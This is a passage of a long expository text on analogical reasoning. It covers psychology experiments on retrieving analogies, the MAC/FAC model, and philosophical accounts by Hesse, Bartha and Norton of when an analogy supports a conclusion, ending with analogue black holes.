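The difference between 25 and 44 per cent suggests that structure contributes to retrieval. Holyoak and Koh tested this with a story about an expensive light bulb in a physics laboratory. Its filament has broken, and a laser strong enough to mend it would shatter the glass, so someone aims several weak lasers at it from different directions. Each student read one of four versions of the story and later tried the tumour problem.

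Some versions reduced the surface similarity by replacing the lasers with ultrasound, which is less like X-rays. The structural change was to make several machines necessary because no single one was strong enough, rather than because the glass was at risk. Each version had about 16 students.

| Version of the story | Solved before a hint | Solved in all, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
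| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Lasers, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the equipment hurt performance about as much as changing the reason did. After the hint, changing the equipment had little effect, but changing the reason still hurt performance. Surface similarity therefore helped people find the source but made little difference to how well they could use it.

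This experiment and the Karla experiment don't establish how much each kind of similarity matters in general, because the measured effect depends on how large a change the experimenters make. Replacing lasers with ultrasound is a much smaller change than replacing a hawk with a country.

Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature a stored case shares with the current problem, whether surface or structural, adds a little to that case's activation. In their account, the case comes to mind once its total activation passes a threshold.

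### A quick search, then a careful comparison

*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) presents a computer model of this pattern. The name stands for "many are called but few are chosen". SME can test whether two descriptions have the same structure, but running it on everything in memory would take too long, so MAC/FAC searches in two stages.

The MAC stage summarises each description as a content vector, which lists how often each kind of relation or attribute occurs but not how they are connected. To compare two descriptions, the program multiplies their counts for each item and adds the results to get a score called the dot product. It can do this for everything in memory at once, and it keeps the highest-scoring case and any others that score within 10 per cent of it.

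A simplified example shows how people can miss a good analogy. Suppose someone remembers the eagle story and the missile attack story, then reads about Karla for the first time.

| Item counted | Karla (target) | Eagle | Two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feathers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Country | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Computers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand over | 1 | 1 | 1 |
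| Promise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cause | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Dot product with Karla** | | **10** | **7** |

The cut-off is 9, so the program drops the story about the countries. The causes in the eagle story are arranged differently from those in Karla's story, but the vector records only that there are two causes.

The FAC stage then runs SME on the remaining cases and again keeps the best match and any close rivals. SME scores most of the analogies in the Karla materials above the surface matches, much as people do, but it can compare only the cases that the MAC stage passes on. SME also counts shared attributes, so the program returns a look-alike if only look-alikes get through.

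Content vectors count relations too, so the model can occasionally retrieve an analogy with no surface similarity, particularly when nothing in memory looks much like the target. The model therefore accounts for rare insights as well as the usual failure to find a helpful analogy. Relying on surface similarity is still often sensible. Remembering other bicycles helps someone ride an unfamiliar one, for example. Surface similarity misleads people mainly when two things look alike but work differently.

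### Does everyday memory do better?

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar argued that laboratory experiments make people look worse at analogy than they are. People who read a story because an experimenter asks them to may form only a shallow impression of it, whereas people in everyday life have goals they care about. *Bridging the "retrieval gap"* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2000 study in which Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar had people produce their own analogies. The participants imagined that a non-profit organisation had hired them to argue for or against a political strategy. Most of their analogies came from outside politics and economics.

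Máximo Trench, Ricardo Minervino and their colleagues objected that people can produce an analogy without retrieving one from memory. Someone arguing against spending cuts, for example, can invent a family that saves money by not eating. The researchers added that people may have had fewer political cases in memory to draw on. In their own experiments, they asked which real memories a situation brought back. People who read about the theft of a bicycle were more likely to recall the theft of another vehicle than the theft of a password, even though theft is a familiar concept.

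Emmanuel Sander's group at the University of Geneva replied that this doesn't show which kind of similarity prompted the recall, because a stolen vehicle resembles a stolen bicycle in both surface and structure. The group had already argued that structure matters in *Structural similarity superiority in a free-recall reminding paradigm* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2018), and it published further evidence in 2020. The 2026 experiments separate the two kinds of similarity by using familiar patterns in unfamiliar settings.

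In the first of these experiments, 133 students read short anecdotes and reported any memories that came to mind. One anecdote was about someone who resolves to exercise every day and drops out after three days. In the second, 81 other students read versions that kept the same pattern but applied it to an unusual subject, such as resolving to knit every day and giving up after three days.

| Memory shares with the anecdote | Usual subject (502 memories) | Unusual subject (311 memories) |
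|---|---|---|
| Subject and full pattern | 319 | 24 |
| Full pattern only | 59 | 211 |
| Subject only | 15 | 16 |
| Part of the pattern, or nothing | 109 | 60 |

With the usual subjects, most memories matched in both subject and pattern, as Trench and Minervino's group would expect. With the unusual subjects, memories that shared only the pattern outnumbered those that shared only the subject by 13 to 1. For example, people who read about abandoned knitting remembered other abandoned resolutions but rarely other knitting.

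This is convincing evidence that a familiar pattern can bring back memories that have little else in common with the present situation. It is weaker evidence that people usually recall structural matches more readily than surface ones, because nobody knows how many memories of each kind the students had. A student who has never knitted, for example, can't recall knitting. Raynal and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that structural matches were more common for all five anecdotes, including one about a disappointing gift of a pen for university. No student recalled a memory that shared only the subject of that anecdote. Students must have plenty of memories of pens, but an ordinary pen may not bring any particular one to mind. The anecdotes were also only a sentence long and came close to stating the pattern outright. The Karla experiment controlled what people had read, but most people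 have no ready name for the kinds of plot it used.

Raynal and Sander's 2025 review offers an explanation for both sets of results. The review draws on about a hundred studies from the past fifty years, according to AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?*, a University of Geneva press release. In the review's model, ADAPTER (As Deep As Possible Target Encoding and Retrieval), retrieval depends on how a person understands the present situation. Someone with a familiar category for the pattern, such as "making up an excuse", will use it and recall other excuses. Someone without one will focus on the people and objects and recall cases that look similar.

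It is too early to call this "the end of a debate", as the press release does. The model fits many earlier findings, but to test it, researchers need to establish which categories people have available before seeing what they recall. Otherwise, they can attribute any success to a familiar category and any failure to the lack of one. The 2026 experiments are a start, since they used categories chosen in advance, but they come from the same group.

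The two sides now agree on more than the dispute suggests. Forbus and colleagues accept that higher-order relations contribute to retrieval, especially among experts and people who study the material closely. Trench and Minervino's group accepts that rare recall of distant analogies doesn't prove that structure has little influence. In a 2025 survey in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gentner still lists the tendency to retrieve by surface features as a main finding of the 1980s, but notes that others have since disputed it. Raynal and colleagues accept that people usually retrieve memories similar in both surface and structure when they have them, and that surface similarity helps determine which excuse or theft comes to mind. They also accept that surface similarity usually guides retrieval when the material is unfamiliar and people read it superficially.

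Raynal and colleagues suggest adding a first stage to MAC/FAC in which familiar categories shape the description of the target. The existing program could use such descriptions with little change. If "abandoned resolution" appears in the descriptions of both the knitting and the gym, it raises their dot product like any other shared item.

Researchers still disagree about how often everyday situations fit a category people already have. Both sides make the same prediction for the tumour problem, because few people have a ready category for weak forces that converge on a target.

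### What helps people find the analogy

If the obstacle is the lack of a category, comparing examples is the best-supported way to form one. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak had students read two stories with the converging solution and describe how they were alike. One was about the fortress, and in the other a fire chief has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze all at once. These students solved the tumour problem more often than students who had read only one, both before and after a hint. Those whose descriptions captured more of the shared solution did best, which suggests that they had formed a schema.

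Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested how far this benefit extends. The table gives some of their results.

| Training | When the tumour problem came | Solved without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Two stories, no comparison | Immediately | 16% |
| Two stories, general comparison | Immediately | 47% |
| Two stories, general comparison | After 30 minutes on another task | 11% |
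| Two stories, general comparison | After a week | 7% |
| Three stories, detailed questions, reworded problem | After a week | 74% |

Students who read two stories without comparing them did little better on the problem than people who had read none. Making a general comparison helped, but the benefit disappeared after half an hour on an unrelated task. The students hadn't forgotten the stories, since 71 per cent of those who had compared them solved the problem after the half-hour when given a hint. Moving to a different task was apparently enough to stop them from connecting the stories to the problem.

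One problem was that asking students to compare stories in general terms drew their attention to irrelevant similarities, such as a hero who saves the day. Catrambone and Holyoak therefore asked more specific questions, such as why it mattered that the soldiers all arrived at the same time. They also added a third example and reworded the tumour problem to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once". With all these changes, 17 of 23 students solved the problem a week later without a hint.

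That is a large improvement, but the group was small and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The wording clearly mattered, because in an earlier experiment with the detailed questions and an extra practice problem, 53 per cent of students solved the reworded version and only 18 per cent solved the original. Problems outside the laboratory are seldom worded like the training, so 74 per cent is probably close to the best one can expect.

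Comparison also helps with practical skills. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation strategies to novices. People who compared two cases did markedly better than people who studied the same two cases separately. Students in courses that teach by cases may therefore miss what the cases have in common if they study them one at a time.

Naming the shared pattern can also help. Raynal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Snoddy and Kurtz taught people a category called "problem-as-a-solution". Participants summarised several examples under that label and practised applying it to new ones, which made them better at retrieving the examples when they met a problem that looked different. Experts already have many such categories, but they still recall problems that are only superficially similar. In a study by Laura Novick, as described by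 Gentner and colleagues in 1993, expert mathematicians often recalled such problems first, just as novices did, but rejected them more quickly.

All this training comes before the problem, so it is little help to someone whose useful experience is already in the past. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found in *Reviving inert knowledge* that comparing two examples now also makes people more likely to recall earlier events with the same structure, even if they never compared those events with anything at the time. This effect is called late abstraction. Based on MAC/FAC, the reason may be that a schema leaves out most of the characters and objects, so a search that starts from it has fewer details to match with memories that are only superficially similar. Someone stuck on a problem can therefore try comparing it with a second problem of the same kind, even an unsolved one, and working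 out what the two have in common before searching memory for an answer.

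## What separates a good argument by analogy from a bad one?

Mapping a source onto a target produces a candidate inference, which may still be false. The oldest advice on how far to trust it is to count the similarities and differences between the two domains, on the view that similarities strengthen the argument and differences weaken it.

### Counting likenesses

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character called Philo argues that an analogy becomes weaker as the things compared become less alike. People who know that blood circulates in some humans don't doubt that it circulates in others. Inferring that it circulates in humans because it does in frogs and fish is less certain, though still strong. Inferring that sap circulates in plants because blood circulates in animals is much weaker, and those who did so turned out to be wrong. Philo applies the same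 principle to an argument for God. A house must have had a builder, but he says the universe is so unlike a house that we can only guess it had a similar cause.

John Stuart Mill later quantified the idea, arguing that if long observation shows that two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the odds are nine to one that a further property of the first also belongs to the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refutes the counting rule with an example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", applied to line segments. For instance, every swan has the same colour as itself, and if one swan matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups. By the counting rule, this gives at least a little support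 to the idea that line segments of the same length also gather in groups. That is absurd, because the shared properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

It is also unclear what counts as one likeness. "Both planets orbit the sun" could count as one, or as several if the orbits also have similar shapes and directions.

Mill saw part of the problem with counting likenesses. He left out any likeness known to be unconnected with the conclusion, and he showed that likenesses can even count against it. His example was life on the Moon. The Moon is solid and nearly round like the Earth and gets about as much sunlight, but it seemed to have no air or water, which life on Earth needs. Mill reasoned that anything living there would have to depend on quite different causes, so the Moon's other resemblances to the Earth were evidence against life there.

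Textbooks therefore add that an argument is better if its conclusion is modest, if the arguer knows a lot about both domains, if the likenesses are causal or structural, and if several analogies point the same way. These guidelines can conflict. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and get their light from it, and because some have moons and turn on an axis. Susan Stebbing found this suggestive, since Reid concluded only that life there was "not unreasonable" to expect. Mill gave such arguments almost no weight because people knew so little about the planets. Elsewhere Reid called life on other planets quite probable, a bolder claim that needs more support. The textbook list also includes relevance, which would help settle such cases, but it doesn't explain how to judge it.

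### Hesse's three conditions

Mary Hesse, whose two-column table appeared earlier, tried to say which likenesses matter. In 1966 she set three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy in science:

- **Observable likeness.** The known likenesses must include some that people can observe without relying on a theory.
- **Causal connection.** In the source, the feature to be carried over must be causally connected with the known likenesses.
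- **No essential difference.** Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential feature of the source.

Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, gives Hesse's simplest example, which concerns whether there might be people on the Moon.

| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical |
| Has an atmosphere | Has no atmosphere |
| Has people | ? |

The similarities and differences here are equal in number, so counting them doesn't settle whether the argument is good. The argument fails Hesse's conditions, because people need air and a planet's being round does nothing to produce people. These conditions improve on counting because they recognize that an argument can list many similarities and still have no support. But each condition also excludes some good arguments.

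Hesse meant observable likenesses such as the one between an echo and a reflection, which people noticed long before they had theories of sound and light. Mathematicians often argue by analogy without any likeness of this kind. Requiring one also causes problems in physics. John Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the requirement leads us to undervalue the comparison of gravity with electrical force, which was fruitful because both forces obey laws of the same form.

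Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning is a counterexample to the causal condition. In the laboratory, pointed metal rods attracted what Franklin called the electrical fluid. In 1749 he listed twelve ways in which this fluid agreed with lightning, including its colour, crooked path, crack and sulphurous smell. He asked whether points would probably attract lightning too, and ended: "Let the experiment be made." Nobody knew of a causal link between the twelve shared properties and attraction to points, yet the argument was good enough to justify the experiment. A defender of Hesse could reply that the list suggested lightning and the fluid were the same thing, which would explain all thirteen properties, but Franklin was still trying to find out whether they were the same.

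The third condition is too strict because what is essential depends on the inference. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a flowing fluid. They later discovered that heat can turn into work, so heat is not conserved, and Hesse held that this made the analogy unacceptable. That seems right for a steam engine. But in a metal bar heated at one end, no heat turns into work, and the fluid analogy still gives correct answers.

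### Does a closer structural match give more support?

Gentner used systematicity, the preference for matching whole connected systems, to explain how people choose a mapping. She treated evaluation as a separate step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons not to take a good structural match as evidence that the inference is true.

A closer match between two domains does not always make an analogy stronger. In 1993 Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars shares Antarctica's cold and its effects, so it is a closer match than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold, so this similarity does not strengthen the case for life on Mars today. Ancient Mars was probably the better place for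 life, even though it matches Antarctica less well.

Systematicity does not depend on whether a cause promotes an effect or hinders it. In 2008 Lee and Holyoak also showed that a closer match does not always make an inference more plausible.

Dirk Schlimm raised a different objection in 2008. The standard examples of structure-mapping, such as the solar system and the atom, have many relations and few objects, while mathematical domains often have a vast number of objects and only a few relations. Schlimm's example comes from group theory, but the integers under addition illustrate the difficulty. Matching every number with itself preserves all sums, but so does matching every number with its negative. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes (−2) + (−3) = −5, which is also true. Both mappings are structurally perfect, yet a fact about 5 carries over to 5 under one and to −5 under the other.

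In archaeology, surface similarity can be most of the evidence. Ancient Moche pots from Peru have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today use similar marks to tell their pots apart when several people share a kiln, so the ancient marks probably served the same purpose. This inference depends on how the marks look, which people should disregard according to structure-mapping theory.

### Bartha's articulation model

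Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, so its criticisms of rival theories are partly a case for his own. He thinks the earlier theories go wrong by starting with the similarity between the two domains. In Bartha (2009), *By Parallel Reasoning*, a good argument starts with a clear connection inside the source, and this connection must be capable of holding more generally. He calls his theory the articulation model because the arguer has to articulate that connection. It has two requirements:

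- **Prior association.** The arguer must state how, in the source, the feature to be carried over is connected with the known likenesses. The connection may be a cause, a proof, a function or a statistical correlation.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be no compelling reason to think that the same kind of connection could not hold in the target.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns these requirements into a test. The arguer lists the critical factors, the features of the source that are essential to the connection. At least one of them must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. A critical factor that the target lacks is a critical disanalogy, and it makes the argument fail. Other differences don't matter, however many there are. An argument that passes has prima facie plausibility, which means its conclusion deserves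 investigation.

British court cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as examples of analogy, show that relevant similarities matter more than overall resemblance. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer was liable because its carelessness could foreseeably hurt the customer, who had no chance to examine the drink. A court later extended this principle to engineers whose negligent repairs made a lift collapse. The principle did not apply to a workman hurt by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane is more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the relevant similarity was whether the victim could have discovered the danger.

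The student's inference from pipes to wires fails the same test. Drag against the pipe wall is a critical factor in the inference about the radius, and a wire has no counterpart to it.

### A worked example: rectangles and boxes

The square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. Does the cube then have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area?

**Prove the result in the source.** For a rectangle with sides *a* and *b*,

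((a + b)/2)² − ab = ((a − b)/2)²

The right-hand side is a square, so it is never negative. Therefore

ab ≤ ((a + b)/2)²

and the two sides are equal only when a = b. If the perimeter is fixed, then so is a + b, and the area is largest when the sides are equal. With a perimeter of 20, for example, a 1 by 9 rectangle has an area of 9, a 3 by 7 rectangle has 21, and the square has 25.

Testing the analogy involves listing the critical factors in the proof. The proof uses three facts: the area is a product, the perimeter fixes the sum of the numbers being multiplied, and a product with a fixed sum is largest when those numbers are equal. It doesn't depend on the number of corners or the flatness of the figure.

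**Look for counterparts in the target.** A box with sides *a*, *b* and *c* has volume V = abc, which is again a product. But its surface area is S = 2(ab + bc + ca), and fixing this does not fix a + b + c. A critic could object here. The arguer can answer by squaring the volume:

V² = (ab)(bc)(ca)

This is a product of three numbers whose sum, S/2, is fixed. If the inequality has a version for three numbers, the same kind of proof should work. Nothing known about boxes rules out the conjecture, so it is plausible.

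In this case it is also true, and the inequality for rectangles is enough to prove it. Call the three products x, y and z, and their average m, so that m = S/6. Applying the inequality to x and y, and then to z and m, gives

xy ≤ ((x + y)/2)² and zm ≤ ((z + m)/2)²

Multiplying these, and then applying the inequality to the two averages, gives

xyzm ≤ [((x + y)/2) × ((z + m)/2)]² ≤ ((x + y + z + m)/4)⁴ = m⁴

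Dividing by m leaves xyz ≤ m³. In terms of the box, this means V² ≤ (S/6)³, or

V ≤ (S/6)^(3/2)

The two sides are equal only when ab = bc = ca, which makes the box a cube. With a surface area of 24, the cube has edges of 2 and a volume of 8, while a 1 by 1 by 5.5 box with the same surface area has a volume of 5.5.

Somebody still has to decide what corresponds to what. Perimeter can correspond to either a box's surface area or its total edge length, and each choice leads to a different conjecture. Bartha uses a version in which the box's "perimeter" is fixed. If that means the total length of the edges, then a + b + c is fixed and the three-number inequality applies directly to the sides, so the cube again has the largest volume.

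Here the source supplied both the conjecture and the main tool for proving it. The mathematician George Pólya used the term "leading special case" for a special case whose solution leads to the general one. Bartha contrasts it with a special case that only makes the general result credible. In calculus, for example, an easy proof about the inverse of a function of one variable suggests that something similar holds for many variables, but proving that takes new ideas.

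### A plausible analogy with a false conclusion

Any polygon can be cut into pieces that form any other polygon of the same area. By analogy, one might expect that any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) can be cut into pieces that form any other polyhedron of the same volume. Like the argument about boxes, this analogy goes from flat figures to solid ones.

The proof for polygons has four steps:

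1. Cut the polygon into triangles.
2. Cut each triangle and rearrange the pieces into a rectangle.
3. Cut and rearrange each rectangle into one with a width of 1.
4. Stack these into a single rectangle, whose height then equals the polygon's area.

Two polygons of equal area give the same final rectangle, so reversing the steps for the second polygon turns the first into it.

The first step works in three dimensions, because any polyhedron can be cut into tetrahedra, which are pyramids with triangular bases. But nobody knew how to cut up an arbitrary tetrahedron and rearrange it into a box. This was a reason for doubt, but it did not prove the task impossible.

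In 1900 David Hilbert included the question in his list of problems, and his former student Max Dehn soon proved that two polyhedra of equal volume cannot always be cut up and rearranged into each other. In its modern form, Dehn's proof gives each polyhedron a quantity that cutting and rearranging cannot change. It combines the length of each edge with the angle between the two faces that meet there, and it treats any angle that is a rational fraction of 180° as zero. New edges made by the cuts contribute nothing, because the angles around each of them add up to 180° or 360°. A cube's angles are all 90°, so its total is zero. The faces of a regular tetrahedron meet at about 70.53°, which is not a rational fraction of 180°, and its total is not zero. A cube therefore cannot be cut up and rearranged into a regular tetrahedron, even one of equal volume.

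Before Dehn's proof, the conjecture passed Bartha's test because some of the critical factors had counterparts in three dimensions and none was known to lack one. The proof revealed a critical disanalogy. This doesn't refute the articulation model, which is meant only to identify ideas worth investigating, but it shows that a conjecture can pass the test and still be false.

Bartha explains why passing the test should count for something by imagining an earlier time when a mathematician knew no more about rectangles than she now knows about boxes. She would have been mistaken to dismiss the idea that the square has the largest area, since she later proved it. Her knowledge of boxes now matches her knowledge of rectangles then in every respect that matters to the proof, so she should take the idea about the cube just as seriously. This is a good reason to investigate the idea, but it gives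 no estimate of how often such ideas are true.

### Norton's material theory

Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks it is a mistake to look for a general test of good analogies. Simple schemas allow bad arguments, so philosophers add conditions. New counterexamples then require more conditions, and some of the judgment is always left to intuition. Deductive logic has rules that never fail, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", but nobody has found such a rule for analogy.

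In Norton's material theory, a fact about the particular systems involved justifies an argument by analogy. He calls this the fact of analogy, and he thinks people should investigate it like any other fact. It might be a law that both systems obey, or a rule by which some features determine another. There is no general principle that things alike in some ways are alike in others.

Norton's main example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon, published in 1610. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and eventually joined the bright part. He compared this to sunrise on Earth, when light reaches the mountaintops before the plains.

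The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows in both places. Given that fact, the rest is geometry. A ray that just grazes the Moon at the edge of the light continues in a straight line until it hits the peak. The Moon's radius and this ray form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so

height of peak = √(radius² + distance²) − radius

Some sunlit peaks were more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the boundary between its light and dark parts. Taking the Moon's radius as 1,000 miles and the distance as 100 gives a height of nearly 5 miles. Galileo's own figure was about 4, which Norton says compares well with modern measurements.

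This inference does not depend on the Earth. Norton notes that Galileo could instead have pictured a face turning towards a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first. The risk was in assuming that the moving patches were shadows cast by straight rays. Galileo himself suspected that a layer of dense material surrounded the Moon, so he had to assume that the layer did not bend the light enough to create the bright points.

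The Moon's dark areas also look like seas, but they contain no water. Both arguments compared the Earth with the Moon, so the overall similarity of the two bodies cannot explain why only one worked. The argument from shadows worked because sunlight casts shadows in the same way on both bodies, while the argument from dark areas failed because only the Earth has seas.

Norton also describes how physicists assessed a comparison between the atomic nucleus and a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed similarities, such as that the volume of each grows in proportion to the number of particles in it. They also listed differences, such as that particles in the nucleus obey quantum mechanics while molecules in a drop behave like classical particles. They then tested the comparison's predictions against experiments, rather than trying to weigh one list against the other. The predictions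 were poor for the energy levels of nuclei but good for the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits.

### Is the shared fact where the argument starts or where it ends?

Bartha agrees that no universal schema exists and that Norton's theory suits Galileo's argument. He also accepts that when an analogy succeeds, somebody nearly always finds a fact that covers both domains. His main objection is that people often find this fact only afterward. For rectangles and boxes, the shared fact is a theorem that holds in any number of dimensions, and anyone who already had that theorem would not need the analogy.

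Another of his examples is the light hydrogen emits, which has only certain frequencies. Some nineteenth-century physicists, including George Stoney, compared these to the notes of a vibrating string and looked for whole-number ratios between them. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like strings, which was the idea they were testing. In Bartha's view, the argument was reasonable at the time although its conclusion was false, and Norton's theory cannot accommodate such a case.

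In *Author's responses*, Norton (2020) replies that he wants to explain what justifies an analogy, not how scientists find one. A fact can justify an inference even if the scientist can't state the fact, just as people can reason deductively without knowing the names of the rules. If there is no such fact, the inference is a fallacy. The hydrogen lines come from quantum jumps, so Stoney's argument had no justification, and Norton accepts that result.

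Norton and Bartha are partly answering different questions. Norton's standard explains why successful analogies succeed, but it awkwardly implies that two scientists could reason equally carefully from equally good evidence, and one would commit a fallacy because of a fact that neither could have known. Bartha's standard is more useful for choosing which idea to test next because it depends on what people know at the time. Studying the target, as Norton advises, is still the best way to improve on a merely plausible guess.

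Norton and Bartha are not far apart in practice. Norton grants that an account with both formal and factual elements could be useful to working scientists, and Bartha recommends developing guidelines for particular fields, as archaeologists have begun to do. But Norton (2026) still maintains the underlying principle that background facts are what justify inductive inferences.

### Questions to ask of any analogy

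These accounts differ, but they lead to much the same questions about a particular case. We can apply those questions to Hume's example of blood and sap.

1. **What exactly is the conclusion, and how strongly does the arguer assert it?** "Sap may circulate, so it is worth checking" needs much less support than "sap circulates".
2. **What does the feature depend on in the source?** Blood circulates because a heart pumps it around a closed loop of vessels.
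3. **Does the target have those things, or something that does the same job?** Plants have vessels, but they have no heart.
4. **Does anything in the target work against the conclusion?** Water evaporates from a plant's leaves, so much of what rises from the roots never comes back.
5. **What could someone check in the target itself?** They could measure how much water flows up the stem in a day and how much the leaves give off. If sap circulated as blood does, far more would rise than the leaves lose. The two amounts are usually almost equal, so very little of the water comes back down.

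## Can an analogy confirm a hypothesis, or only suggest it?

We can test whether sap circulates by measuring the water in a plant. Some targets, such as the distant past or the edge of a black hole, cannot be examined directly, and an analogy may be the best argument available about them. It then matters whether the analogy is itself evidence.

In the philosophy of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. In symbols, evidence E confirms hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, when

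P(H | E and K) > P(H | K)

where the bar means "given". This is a weaker sense of "confirm" than the everyday one, because a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts.

Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why arguments by analogy seem to fail the test. When Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, he already knew that they orbit the sun and that some have moons. These facts were part of K, so counting them again as E doesn't change the hypothesis's probability. A new hypothesis may not have a probability yet for the analogy to raise. And Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence can come to accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

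One response is to use analogies only to set a hypothesis's starting probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought they help to show that a hypothesis deserves a high enough starting probability for later evidence to matter. This is close to prima facie plausibility, and it leaves confirmation to the later evidence. Another response is to let people revise their starting probabilities informally, as archaeologists do when they reinterpret old finds, but nobody has given rules for doing this well. Not everyone accepts that analogies need either approach. *Confirmation by analogy* (Nappo, 2022) offers a Bayesian account in which arguments that meet Hesse's conditions can confirm a hypothesis.

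### Adding a premise that makes the argument valid

An extra premise could make an argument by analogy deductively valid, and the argument would then be as strong as its premises. Aristotle's general rule that every war against neighbours is an evil does this, but it makes the source unnecessary, because the conclusion follows without the example of the Thebans.

In the 1980s Todd Davies and Stuart Russell proposed a premise that avoids this problem. A determination rule states that certain features fix another feature, without stating what the result will be:

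Q = F(P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ)

Used cars are one of their examples. Suppose that year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what a car is worth to a particular buyer. If two cars match on all six and the first is worth $9,000 to that buyer, the second must be worth $9,000 too. The first car is essential because the rule alone doesn't give a price. The inference still holds if the list includes something irrelevant, such as colour for a buyer who doesn't care about it.

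The rule fails, however, if the list leaves out something that affects the price, such as a smell of cigarettes in the second car. To establish the rule, someone has to show that nothing outside the list affects the price, which means comparing many pairs of matching cars. That is usually at least as hard as finding out what the second car is worth. The rule is also no help if one car has done 48,000 miles and the other 50,000, unless the buyer knows how much 2,000 miles changes the price.

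A determination rule is even harder to justify in medicine. Schaumann, who guessed from the bent tails of mice that meperidine might be a painkiller, had no list of everything that determines a drug's effects. Researchers test drugs on animals partly to discover reactions that no theory predicted. Stating a determination rule helps show what an argument assumes, but most of the difficulty then lies in justifying the rule.

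The sampling argument is meant to work without such a premise. Mill's nine-to-one odds rested on the assumption that known properties are a fair guide to unknown ones. In 1956 Roy Harrod made this assumption explicit by treating the source's known properties as a random sample of all its properties. If 9 of 10 balls drawn from an urn are red, most of the rest are probably red. Likewise, if the target shares 9 of the source's 10 known properties, it probably shares most of the others.

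The earlier problem with counting similarities applies here too, because nobody can say how many properties the urn contains. The sample also isn't random, because people who favour an analogy list similarities, their critics list differences, and even an impartial observer knows only the properties that were easy to observe.

### A black hole for sound

An analogy can also bring in new evidence through an experiment on the source. The main test case comes from physics.

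In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint radiation. Its temperature would depend on the strength of gravity at the horizon, the boundary beyond which light cannot escape. Hartmann, Dardashti and colleagues (2017), in *Dumb Holes and Bayesian Confirmation*, put this temperature at billionths of a kelvin, which makes a direct test virtually impossible. *On the nature of the black hole information problem* (2025) concludes that experimental confirmation may be out of reach for the foreseeable future.

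The physicist William Unruh found a possible substitute. In a 1972 seminar he had compared light falling into a black hole to the screams of a fish going over a waterfall. Once the fish passes the point where the water moves faster than sound, its screams can't travel back upstream. In 1981 Unruh showed that the comparison extends to the equations. The description of sound in a moving fluid contains the first expression below, and the description of light near a black hole contains the second:

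(speed of sound)² − (speed of flow)²

(speed of light)² − 2GM/r

Here M is the mass of the black hole, r is the distance from its centre and G is the gravitational constant. If the squared speed of a suitable fluid varies with distance as 2GM/r does, the two descriptions have the same form. Each expression is zero at the horizon. Hawking's calculation then also applies to the fluid and predicts that its horizon will emit sound.

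| Fluid (source) | Black hole (target) |
|---|---|
| Sound | Light |
| Moving fluid | Curved spacetime |
| Place where the flow reaches the speed of sound | Event horizon |
| Atoms, which the fluid equations ignore | Unknown small-scale structure of spacetime |
| Sound given off at the horizon | Candidate inference: Hawking radiation |

Several groups have since built such systems, which Unruh called dumb holes because no sound escapes from them. Experiments with water tanks found a related effect, but only when researchers sent in waves to trigger it, whereas a black hole would have to radiate spontaneously. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the spontaneous effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave collectively as a quantum fluid. According to the theory, the sound appears in pairs, with one partner on each side of the horizon. Steinhauer found entanglement,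 a quantum correlation, between the partners, rather than measuring the radiation directly. He could do this only because an experimenter can reach both sides of a horizon in a laboratory. His group later reported that the radiation had the predicted temperature.

Some physicists questioned the 2016 result, but even if everyone accepted it, philosophers would still dispute whether detecting the sound makes it more probable that black holes radiate.

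### The case for confirmation

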